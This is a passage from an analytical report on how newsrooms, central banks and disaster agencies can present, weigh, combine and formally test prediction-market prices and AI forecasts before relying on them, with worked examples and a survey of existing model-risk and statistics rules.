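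Newsrooms have less guidance on how to present a price. The AP Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, now defines prediction markets as "online platforms where people can bet on the outcome of an event", according to PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules for Back-to-School, Football, Midterm Elections and More* (2026). That wording is useful because readers can see that the price comes from bets. Vincent's *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* explains that the BBC cannot take advertising from prediction-market companies because British regulators class them as gambling firms. Neither the BBC nor Reuters appears to have published a rule on displaying odds.

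Pollsters have gone furthest in specifying what to disclose alongside a published number. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its code in June 2026. Its earlier *Call for Comments* proposed that researchers report the number of human responses, suitable measures of precision, and a general statement of the study's limitations. It also proposed that they disclose whether they used AI, what it did, and what human oversight it had. The code applies to surveys, but a newsroom could ask an exchange or an AI company for much the same information.

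### Rewriting "Kalshi says 72%"

Suppose a producer wants to report that "Kalshi says there's a 72% chance the finance minister will go". Every figure in this example is invented.

| Check | What the producer finds |
|---|---|
| Exact terms | The contract pays $1 if she leaves office by 31 December. Her death does not count, and neither does a resignation that takes effect in January. |
| Time | 2.10 pm on Tuesday |
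| Spread | Buyers offer 62 cents and sellers ask 72 cents. The last trade was at 72. |
| Sum traded | 25,000 contracts since September, for which buyers paid about $16,000 |
| Similar questions | Of 40 earlier contracts on ministers at about this price, 24 paid out. |
| Commercial tie | Kalshi pays the channel for each new customer. |

The terms matter because "go" is vaguer than the contract. In early 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both offered contracts on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader. *Kalshi’s AP Deal Is a Credibility Win* (Cross, 2026) reports that the contracts were functionally identical but that the exchanges settled them differently after he died. Similarly, a reader of the Journal's headline about US forces "entering" Iran can't tell whether a brief commando raid would count.

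The 72% figure is the top of the spread, because the last buyer accepted the seller's price of 72 cents. If Monday's last trade was a seller accepting a buyer's offer of 62 cents, the price will seem to have jumped ten points overnight, even though nobody has changed their offer. Before reporting a jump, the producer should check that the offers on both sides have moved. Even then, a single bettor may have moved them in such a small market.

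Trading totals can exaggerate how much money people have risked. Sataua notes that the monthly totals for Kalshi and Polymarket count each contract at the $1 it might pay, not at its purchase price. By that method, this market has $25,000 of trading. If contracts cost 5 cents each, $1,250 of purchases would be counted as $25,000. The number of traders is also useful, where available. Sataua reports that 80% of Polymarket's markets on the 2026 congressional races had fewer than 100 accounts trading.

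The record of 24 out of 40 is a success rate of 60%. With so few cases, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%, so the record neither confirms 72% nor rules it out. The evidence is even weaker if several of the ministers left office together when one government fell. The producer should count the cases from price histories, or ask an outside researcher to do it, instead of relying on the exchange's advertising.

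The report might then read:

> Bettors on Kalshi think the finance minister will probably leave office this year, but they are far from sure. At 2.10 this afternoon, their offers implied a chance of between 62% and 72%, about the same as yesterday. This is a small market, in which buyers have paid about $16,000 since September. Of 40 earlier contracts on ministers at similar prices, 24 paid out. The bet covers only a departure by 31 December, and her death would not count. Kalshi pays this channel for referring new customers.

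This is much less exciting than "Kalshi says 72%", and the producer may well decide not to air it. That would be reasonable for a $16,000 market, especially if the channel has a political correspondent who can ask the minister's colleagues. Vincent advises particular caution with contracts on local politics, where total trading is often only a few hundred dollars.

A ticker has no room for all this, but it can show "Bettors: 62–72% chance minister out by Dec 31; $16,000 bet". CNBC already puts a code on screen that takes viewers to Kalshi. An outlet could instead use a code that links to its own page with the terms, the record and the disclosure.

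### Showing an AI forecast

An AI forecast has no bid-ask spread or trading volume, so a newsroom needs other signs of how firm it is. One is how much the forecast changes when the system answers the same question again. Suppose five runs give 55%, 58%, 60%, 63% and 78%. A producer who wants a dramatic number will be tempted to report only the 78%. The newsroom can prevent such selective reporting by setting the number of runs beforehand and reporting the median, 60%, with the range. The range shows how consistent the system is, but all five answers could still be wrong in the same direction.

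The report should also name the company and the version of the system, and give the date and the exact question, because readers can't tell from "AI predicts" which system made the forecast. The AP Stylebook similarly advises writers to explain what AI agents, systems that act on someone's behalf, are being used for (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). If the company advertises a track record, the newsroom should ask whether the record comes from this version and whether the company recorded the forecasts before the outcomes were known.

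The newsroom should read the AI system's rationale and open the sources that most influenced its forecast. If one of them is Kalshi's price, the newsroom should not present the AI forecast beside that price as a second opinion. If the forecast depends on a single news report, a journalist can call the reporter who wrote it, which the AI system probably did not do.

Some companies also use AI to simulate survey respondents. An outlet that reports the results as a poll would be wrongly telling its audience that people had answered the questions. AAPOR (2026) reported that at least one news outlet, some polling websites and a political candidate had shared polls that were simply made up. The organisation behind them admitted in August 2026 that it had invented them as a "short-term social experiment".

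## How much weight should a new forecast get beside the old ones?

A ministry or central bank considering a new forecast usually has an old one, such as a survey of economists. It can move part of the way from the old number to the new one. How far it should move depends on how good the new source is, how much the two sources' mistakes overlap, and whether a different number would change any decision.

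### How much of a lead to believe

Suppose a new source beats the old one by 0.02 in Brier score in a trial, and the standard error of that lead (the amount by which luck typically moves it) is 0.01. The lead clears the usual bar of two standard errors. But large advantages over a competent old source are rare, and the institution knew that before the trial. If it expected a true advantage of about zero, give or take 0.01, its best estimate after the trial is

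observed lead × τ² / (τ² + *s*²) = 0.02 × 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.0001) = 0.01

Here *s* is the standard error and τ is the spread of true advantages that the institution expected beforehand. Statisticians call that expectation a prior and the adjustment shrinkage. The institution should treat half of the lead as real, and there is still about an 8% chance that the new source is actually worse. If the lead were still 0.02 after four times as many questions, the standard error would be 0.005 and the estimated advantage would rise from 0.01 to 0.016.

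Shrinkage matters even more when an institution tries several sources and keeps the best. If ten AI forecasters are equally good and luck typically moves each one's score by 0.01, the winner will still finish about 0.015 ahead of the average. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe the same problem in online experiments, where companies use the same data to pick a winner and measure its lead.

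The answer depends heavily on the prior. With the same trial result, a τ of 0.005 gives an estimate of 0.004, and a τ of 0.03 gives 0.018. It is best to estimate τ from earlier candidates. Suppose the measured leads of twenty earlier candidates had a standard deviation of 0.014, and each lead had a standard error of 0.01. The variance of the leads is then about 0.0002, and luck accounts for 0.0001 of it. The remaining 0.0001 is τ², so τ is about 0.01. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that such estimates of τ are unreliable when there are few candidates, and that shrinkage underestimates a candidate that is truly far better than the rest.

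An institution without earlier candidates must take its prior from published results. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov put the possible advantage over a heavily traded market at roughly 0.01 to 0.03, because such a market's prices are already close to calibrated. A good forecaster might achieve that, so the institution should expect less from a typical one. Even a prior centred on zero may be generous, since most of the forecasters on ForecastBench did significantly worse than the market price. Centring the prior on −0.01 would cut the estimate in the example from 0.01 to 0.005.

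Shrinkage corrects only for luck, not for leakage in a backtest.

### A less accurate source can still help

A new source doesn't have to beat the old one to be useful. In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to combine two forecasts so that the errors of the combination vary as little as possible. Their method, which Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review along with fifty years of later work, gives the new source a weight of

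*w* = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the old source the rest. σ₁² is the variance of the old source's errors, σ₂² is the variance of the new source's, and ρ is the correlation between them. The formula assumes that neither source is consistently too high or too low.

If the new forecast and the old one are equally accurate, each gets half the weight, and the average has (1 + ρ)/2 of the error variance of either one alone, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging leaves 95% of the variance when the correlation is 0.9 and 75% when it is 0.5.

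A ministry choosing a second source might therefore prefer the less accurate candidate:

| | Error variance (old source = 1) | Correlation with old source | Best combination with old source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Candidate B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

The new source gets a positive weight only if ρ, the correlation between the two sources' errors, is less than σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the old source's error standard deviation to the new one's. A new source with twice the old one's error variance therefore helps only if the correlation is below 0.71.

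### Why a plain average is hard to beat

Nobody knows the variances and the correlation beforehand, and a short record gives poor estimates of them. Estimating the weight from *n* independent past forecasts increases the error variance of the combination by a fraction of roughly 1/*n*. With 20 past forecasts, the increase is about 5%, which cancels the benefit of adding candidate A. The right weight for A is 0.5, and the estimate of it would have a standard error of about 0.5.

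A plain average avoids this problem and usually loses little accuracy. Averaging candidate B equally with the old source leaves 82% of the error variance instead of 81%. An estimated weight would need a record of about 90 independent forecasts to do as well.

Economists call the repeated success of plain averages the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Smith and Wallis with the explanation above, that errors in the weights exceed the gains from weighting. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that the best weights can change when the economy changes. Wang and colleagues cite a study of growth and unemployment forecasts in which few elaborate methods beat the plain average.

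Equal weights make sense only for sources of similar quality. If the new source's errors have twice the variance of the old one's and a correlation of 0.8 with them, a plain average of the two forecasts has 32% more error variance than the old source alone.

Some evidence also supports using estimated weights. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models about 94 events that happened after their training data ended. Replacing a plain average of their forecasts with a weighted combination fitted to 160 earlier questions lowered the Brier score from 0.313 to 0.241. A model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy rank (−0.08). However, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the weighting mostly compensated for poor forecasts, which the models made without access to search.

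In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) use a compromise that an institution could copy. They leave the old forecast unchanged until 150 questions have been settled. After that they use shrinkage again, applied to the AI's weight instead of the lead. They combine two estimates of the proper weight, one from all questions and one from questions of the same kind, such as those from a particular market. With *n* settled questions of that kind, the second estimate counts for *n*/(*n* + 50) of the result, so the two count equally after 50 questions.

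### Adding AI forecasts to markets and crowds

Tiwari and colleagues tested this method on 4,974 past questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of their four AI models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Adding the AI forecasts to the existing ones still improved the score by 3.35%, from 0.0757 to 0.0732.

The improvement came mostly from markets and crowds with few forecasters. The AI models had a combined weight of about 0.20 in the quarter with the least participation and about 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If a market price implies a 70% chance of a rate cut and the AI forecast is 55%, the combined forecast is 67% with the first weight and 69.6% with the second. On Polymarket, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. An AI forecast is therefore more likely to be useful beside a thinly traded health contract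 than beside a contract on a Federal Reserve decision.

These were backtests of models without search, so leakage is possible. A later test on 1,173 questions from 2026 gave a similar gain of 0.0023, but the confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 0.0049.

Tests on harder questions disagree. The blend of AI forecasts and prices that slightly beat well-traded markets in the test by Alur and colleagues gave the AI about one third of the weight, with a confidence interval from 12% to 47%. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, found no such benefit on 144 questions from September 2026, for which they had saved search results before the outcomes were known:

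| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single AI model | 0.217 |
| Average of four AI models | 0.219 |
| Half AI average, half market | 0.189 |
| One-fifth AI average, four-fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

From these scores, Bates and Granger's formula gives the AI models a best weight slightly below zero. But the last two rows are too close to separate. If the AI average typically differed from the market by 20 points, the one-fifth blend differed from it by four, and luck would typically move the gap between the two scores by about 0.003 over 144 questions.

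The AIA Forecaster could also keep searching as it learned more, while the models in ForecastGym had to use saved search results. Tao and colleagues attribute far more of the models' large misses to missing information than to misreading what they had. In one case, every search service returned projections that an album would sell at most 46,000 copies in its first week. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. An AI forecaster can't correct a market whose traders have better data, so institutions shouldn't apply a weight estimated for one system and one set of questions to another.

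People can also combine forecasts by working with an AI. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites a preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when researchers had told the AI to be overconfident. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), only people who worked closely with the AI matched or beat the market. Those who left the question to the AI, or used it to confirm their own view, fell far short. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who worked closely with it may already have been better forecasters.

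### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

An institution that asks models from several companies may not get independent opinions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 past Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, without search, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging all three leaves 85% of one model's error variance, about the same as averaging 1.2 independent models.

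Spiro contrasts the models' error correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but 0.77 overstates how alike the models' judgement is. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so when an event with a 20% chance happens, every sensible forecast is far too low. Even forecasters who misjudge probabilities independently therefore have correlated errors. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions, against about 0.175 for the models, which suggests that surprising outcomes alone could produce a correlation of up to about 0.5. The rest probably comes from shared gaps in knowledge and shared habits, such as all three models' tendency to overestimate the chance of a "yes".

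Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem, because models can be wrong in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Part of the gap arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

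When models share mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best model was right 91% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98% of the time, but the vote gave no way to tell which. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that models asked separately for trading signals shared a bullish error. Agreement among models can also falsely reassure a central bank. Before the Norwegian central bank's decision in September 2026, all four models in ForecastGym lowered their probability of a rate rise because they kept giving weight to softer inflation. The market's probability went up, and the bank raised rates.

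Some models do add variety. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of their five models, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose the best team and scored it on the same questions, so the winner's curse applies here too.

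Using different search services may also add variety. In ForecastGym, about four in five web pages appeared in the results of only one of the four services. Changing the service moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, though most of that came from a single poor service. The four models differed by at most 0.027 when given the same evidence.

### When a new number changes the decision

A better forecast is worth something to an institution only if it leads to a better decision. Consider an agency that can pay a cost *C* to prevent a loss *L*. Acting always costs *C*, and not acting costs *pL* on average, where *p* is the probability of the event. The agency should act when

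*p* > *C*/*L*

Under the cost-loss rule, an institution should act when the probability of a loss exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* uses this rule to show why users need probabilities and not just a yes or no. If acting costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $5 million, the threshold is 20%. A new forecast that moves the probability from 15% to 25% therefore changes the decision, while one that moves it from 10% to 15% does not, however accurate it is.

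The rule can also make weighting easier. If the old source gives 15% and the new one gives 35%, the combined forecast reaches the 20% threshold when the new source has a quarter of the weight. The agency doesn't need the exact weight, only whether the new source deserves more than a quarter. If it isn't sure, the choice is probably close and a mistake would cost little. For example, if the true probability is 15%, acting costs $1 million and saves an average of $750,000, for an average net loss of $250,000.

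Repeated false alarms can make people lose trust, and *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* proposes counting that loss. If each false alarm did another $500,000 of damage this way, the threshold in the example would rise from 20% to 27%.

### Using a source now or waiting

The same reasoning applies to adopting a source. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that a company should make an irreversible investment, even one with a positive expected return, only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) reports calculations in which it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

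Suppose a new source has a 60% chance of being good. A good source would save a ministry $2 million a year for five years, while a bad one would cost it $2 million a year. The ministry would learn within one year whether the source is good.

| Choice | If good | If bad | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit for five years now | $10m | −$10m | $2m |
| Test for a year, then adopt if good | $8m | $0 | $4.8m |
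| Use now, drop after a year if bad | $10m | −$2m | $5.2m |

Early use is better than waiting here only because the ministry can stop using the source. It is better whenever the chance that the source is good, times a year's benefit, exceeds the chance that it is bad, times a year's damage. This favours early use for inexpensive, reversible actions where delay would do harm, such as moving two analysts to another country desk for a week. If a bad source did $4 million of damage in its first year, waiting would be better.

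Waiting is also worthwhile only if the ministry learns something from it. If it learned nothing from the year's test, adopting the source a year late would bring an expected $1.6 million, less than committing immediately. A central bank that tests a source only on its own rate decisions learns very little in a year, so it has little reason to wait for more data unless it can also test the source on other questions.

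The strongest objection to using a new forecast early is that official use is hard to reverse. Once a ministry publishes a forecast, people expect to see it, and they may give it more weight than its accuracy deserves. The staff who ran the old survey may leave, and officials who backed the new source will be reluctant to call it a mistake. In the example, early use beats waiting only if there is at least an 88% chance that the ministry would drop the source if it turned out to be bad. Few institutions could honestly promise that without deciding beforehand what would make them stop.

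### When everyone uses the same model

When institutions all switch to the same, more accurate forecaster, each can lower its own risk of error while raising the risk that they all err together. Suppose ten finance ministries use separate forecasts, each with a 5% chance of a serious error in a given year. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more ministries make a serious error in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten then switch to one AI model with a 4% chance of a serious error, each ministry's risk falls slightly, but there is now a 1 in 25 chance that all ten make a serious error at once. Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture.

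Using different models may help less than it seems. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Random rankings would have left out 0.3%. That comparison overstates the problem, because some applicants were unsuitable and good employers should agree to reject them. But a mistake that the models share would also leave a suitable applicant with no interviews.

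There is no clear sign yet that AI models have made expert human forecasters more alike. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the AI models' answers, but no more than one would expect if both were moving towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so the result is weak evidence that AI models have had no such effect.

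An institution can help keep its sources independent by having each one forecast before it sees the others. Tiwari and colleagues found that showing AI models the existing forecast roughly halved what they added to it, and some AI forecasters look up market prices on their own. A ministry's economists should likewise write down their own probability before they see the AI's.

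## What steps should come before reliance, and which rules already require them?

An institution's promise to drop a bad forecast source is more credible if, before adopting the source, the institution wrote down what would count as bad. Several rules for untested models and statistics already call for something similar. Most were not written with prediction markets or AI forecasters in mind, and American bank supervisors explicitly exclude most AI forecasters from theirs.

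### Rules for banks' models

A letter called SR 11-7 was American supervisors' main guidance on banks' models for 15 years. In April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. Both letters cover models that commercial banks use, such as one that estimates how many borrowers will default. They do not govern the Federal Reserve's own forecasts, but a central bank could follow the same steps.

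Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank should start by stating clearly what the model is for. Experts who are independent of the developers and senior enough to force changes should then look for weaknesses. The bank should generally test the model before first using it, and afterwards check whether the gap between its output and real outcomes stays within thresholds the bank has set. If the need is urgent, the bank can use the model before testing is complete, provided it warns users of the model's limits and restricts or closely monitors its use. The bank should also test models it buys, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

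A bank that fed Kalshi's prices into a model would probably have to treat them as third-party data. It would need to understand how the prices are formed and check how accurate they have been for the intended use. Even if they had been accurate just before Federal Reserve meetings, the bank would have to check separately before using a contract on whether there will be a recession next year, because the guidance treats each new use as a new source of risk.

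A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", which rules out any forecaster built on a language model. Banks must choose their own controls for these systems. The OCC, another of the supervisors, adds in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of such AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves in the meantime.

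The guidance is a good template, but it is also not binding, so it does not require anyone to test an AI forecaster. Supervisors expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

### British rules for analysis and new statistics

The British government's rules for official analysis cover AI. The 2025 edition of *The AQuA Book*, the Government Analysis Function's guide to checking such analysis, includes advice on "black box" models, whose inner workings users cannot see or easily understand. These include most AI and any proprietary model. The book requires that officials check all analysis and that someone independent of the analyst do part of the checking.

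Analysis needs more checking when its method is untried, when it has a large effect on the public, or when a decision rests on it alone rather than on a broad body of evidence. A finance ministry could therefore check an AI forecast of unemployment fairly lightly if it considers the forecast alongside three others, but it would have to do much more if that forecast alone determined whether to release money for job support.

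The book also calls for repeatable analysis, meaning that the same inputs should give about the same answer. An AI forecaster can meet this standard if its operator saves the search results and keeps the old version of the model available. Nobody can rerun a market, although anyone can look up its past prices.

British statisticians give useful but unproven figures the temporary label "official statistics in development", which replaced "experimental statistics" in September 2023. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance on producing official statistics in development* (2023) requires each release to open with an account of the methods and quality, and requires the producer to publish a plan for the development work. The ONS's *How to interpret official statistics in development* warns readers that such figures may be more uncertain than others.

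A ministry that published an AI nowcast of unemployment could use the same wording, but the label would not cover a price on a private exchange, which is not an official statistic. The label's weakness is that the producer decides when to apply and remove it. The Government Statistical Service's *Guidance on Experimental Statistics* (2019) makes this the producer's sole responsibility, with advice from its own chief statistician. The development plan has to cover who, why, what and when, but not how accurate the figures must become.

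### How intelligence analysts state a probability

American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ties verbal terms to ranges of probability. For example, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. If a market price rose from 56% to 79%, the term would still be "likely", but a rise from 79% to 81% would change it to "very likely". The ranges hide real movement, but they also keep readers from making too much of a change of a few points in a thinly traded market.

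The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence, and analysts must not combine the two in one sentence. A market price supplies only the likelihood. An analyst who used one might write: "The minister will likely leave office this year. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on a small market whose traders we cannot identify." Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, which is nearly impossible when the sources are anonymous traders but easier when an AI forecaster lists the pages it read.

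### The Bank of England marks its own forecasts

Central banks have rarely had to put their own forecasts through tests like these. After the Bank of England badly underestimated inflation in 2021 and 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His April 2024 report criticised outdated software and a main economic model with "significant shortcomings", as quoted in The Independent's *Bank of England staff use ‘out-of-date’ software to make economic forecasts*. Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data* reproduces the report's 12 recommendations. In the fifth, the most relevant here, Bernanke warned that building each forecast by small changes to the last one can hide deeper faults, and he wanted staff to identify large errors and explain them regularly.

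The Bank of England (2024) accepted all 12 recommendations the same day. It published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) in January 2026. Staff compared the Bank's forecasts with simple statistical models, its main economic model run mechanically, and a survey of outside forecasters. They gave each statistical method only the data available when the Bank made its forecast. None of the alternatives would have beaten the Bank over the past decade. But the Bank's unemployment forecasts had been too high since 2015, and inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, over eight percentage points above its forecasts from mid-2021. Later rises in energy prices explained about half of that miss.

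The Bank has published its code, so researchers could add an AI forecaster to the comparison. To decide whether to use it, the Bank would have to consider more than its accuracy. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, writes in the report's foreword that a forecast must also help the rate-setting committee discuss the economy and explain its decisions. A more accurate forecast might not do this if it lacks a convincing explanation.

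The Bank's recent history also shows that institutions can fail to scrutinize a market price they have long used. Its forecasts assume that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets. In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) points out that this path has predicted rates very poorly for at least 20 years. It also contains a risk premium, which recently made the assumed rates too high. Taylor thinks this helps explain why the Bank's forecasts erred in one direction from February 2025 to February 2026. He would consider replacing the market path with one from a model, as Sweden's central bank does.

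In April 2026, with energy prices swinging during the war in Iran, the Bank of England published three scenarios instead of its well-known central forecast. It had done this only once before in recent memory, in May 2020. Taylor says the reaction was mostly positive, though he wants to keep a central forecast because every scenario is a departure from one. The suspension did no obvious harm, and by November the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again described a main path, with inflation rising to around 5% by the middle of 2027.

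### Accurate forecasts that hardly anyone used

The largest official experiment with prediction markets produced forecasts that intelligence reports rarely cited, a problem that testing would not have fixed. In 2010, American intelligence agencies opened a market on their classified network, where officers traded for points. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market. Its funding ran out in 2020.

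Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. They sorted the answers under five headings:

| Obstacle | Interviewees whose answers mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as threats to experts' status | 15 |
| Little interest in numerical probabilities | 14 |
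| Not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 12 |
| Difficulty of use | 2 |
| Lack of transparency | 2 |

The top three are too close to rank. The interviewees were also answering a question about how to make future projects last, and most had some connection with forecasting projects. Still, hardly anyone mentioned that the method was opaque, a common objection to both markets and AI.

The market also had no permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments, took it over and then handed it back to the research agency that had built it, which decided that running a finished system was not its job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* adds that the agencies' forecasting tournaments favoured questions that were easy to settle over those that policymakers needed answered.

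Britain seemed to do better with Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting site its government opened in April 2020. Within a year, 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and elsewhere had made over 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cited the site as proof that such projects could survive inside a government. In 2023 Cosmic Bazaar began comparing its forecasts with those of an American programme, according to INFER (2023).

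Cosmic Bazaar has since ended, but Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* reports that the British work may restart at a London think tank. It also describes Glimt, a Swedish site where the public forecasts questions that Ukrainian officials have asked, so at least someone wants the answers. By contrast, Asterisk reports that Metaculus has had little effect on institutions despite publishing thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years.

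### Seven steps

Put together, these rules and failures suggest seven steps. No single rule contains them all.

| Step | What the institution does | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question and benchmark | Writes down the decision, the exact question, the forecast it uses now, and who will use the new one | Statement of purpose (Federal Reserve) |
| 2. Parallel running | Records both forecasts before the outcomes are known | European weather forecasters' long trial of their AI model |
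| 3. Pass mark | Decides what result is good enough before seeing any | Performance thresholds (Federal Reserve) |
| 4. Labelled, limited use | Tells users the forecast is on trial and caps its influence | "In development" label (Office for Statistics Regulation) |
| 5. Monitoring | Scores it on fixed dates and publishes the errors | *Forecast Evaluation Report* (Bank of England) |
| 6. Retesting | Compares old and new versions whenever the model or the contract's terms change | Change control (Government Analysis Function) |
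| 7. Withdrawal | States in advance what will end or suspend use | None of these rules sets a condition in advance |

Existing practice is weakest on the last step. When a model goes wrong, the American guidance suggests adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it, but does not mention giving it up. The British statistics regulator does expect producers to decide at the end of development whether to keep publishing.

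The order can change when errors would do little harm. Staff briefings can include a forecast on trial during the parallel run, as long as no decision rests on it. The institution must still set the pass mark before it sees the results, because staff who know that a new source fell slightly short can find a reason to accept it anyway.

The three plans below apply these steps. Their figures are invented unless the text gives a source.

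| | Central bank | Newsroom | Disaster agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to show rate-setters Kalshi's forecast of next month's inflation | Whether to show market odds in political stories | Whether to send supplies before a flood |
| Outcomes a year | 12 | 60 contracts priced at 60–80 cents | 20 floods, from about six storms |
| Cost of an error | Small, because the survey of economists stays in the briefing | A misled audience and a correction | $200,000 for a false alarm, $1 million for a missed flood |
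| Pass mark | Not meaningfully worse than the survey | 35 to 49 of the 60 events happen | Lower total cost, even without its best storm |

### A central bank

The Federal Reserve paper on Kalshi suggested that prediction markets like it could become a "new benchmark" for measuring expectations, according to Central Banking's *Fed paper touts prediction market data for monetary policy*. Suppose the bank wants to add Kalshi's inflation forecast to a briefing that already contains a survey of economists.

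Each month, staff subtract the survey's error from the market's. The Federal Reserve paper's results imply that this gap has a standard deviation of about 0.06 percentage points. Luck alone will therefore typically move the average gap by 0.017 points after one year (0.06/√12) and by 0.01 points after three.

If the bank demands proof that the market is *better*, by the usual two standard deviations, the market must finish 0.02 points ahead over three years. The lead in the Federal Reserve paper was 0.018, so the market would just fail. But the bank does not need a better forecast to justify a second line in a briefing. It could instead ask for good evidence that the market is not more than 0.03 points worse, since a difference that small would hardly ever change a rate decision. Then the market passes if it finishes no more than 0.01 points behind:

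0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.03

A market exactly as good as the survey would pass about 84% of the time, and one truly 0.03 points worse would pass about 2% of the time.

The bank may not have to wait three years, because Kalshi's old prices are already a record of forecasts made before the outcomes were known. An AI forecaster has no such record unless somebody saved its answers at the time. The bank probably noticed this market because its early record looked good, so the bank should still collect a year of new results.

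Once a year, staff compare the market's forecasts with the survey's over the latest 12 months, and they stop using the market if its forecasts were more than 0.035 points worse on average. They also recheck it if trading collapses or Kalshi changes the contract. Passing this test would not show that the market can forecast inflation two years ahead, which matters more for setting interest rates.

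### A newsroom

A newsroom can start showing labelled odds sooner, because a misleading graphic does less damage than a badly set interest rate. Its producers should log every price they broadcast and score only those prices against the outcomes. Producers favor odds that have just jumped, so the contracts they show may be less reliable than the average contract on the exchange.

Suppose the newsroom shows 60 contracts at around 70 cents in a year. If the prices are calibrated and the events are independent, about 42 of the events should happen, and the number will usually fall between 35 and 49. The editor writes those limits down in January and agrees to stop showing odds on that kind of event if the number falls outside them.

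The test reliably catches only large errors. If events priced at 70 cents happened half the time, the market would still pass about one year in eight. If they happened 60% of the time, it would pass about two years in three. An editor who wants a stricter test has to pool several years of results or share results with other newsrooms. Until then, the newsroom has to rely mostly on the label on the graphic.

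### A disaster agency

The disaster agency faces the most expensive errors. It watches 40 places on several rivers. Sending supplies early to one of them costs $200,000 and prevents $1 million of losses if a flood comes, so the agency should act whenever the chance is above 20%. A new AI weather model now competes with the official river forecast. For two years the agency records what each would have told it to do:

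| | Floods warned of | Floods missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 24 | 16 | 50 | $30.8 million |
| AI model | 30 | 10 | 50 | $26 million |

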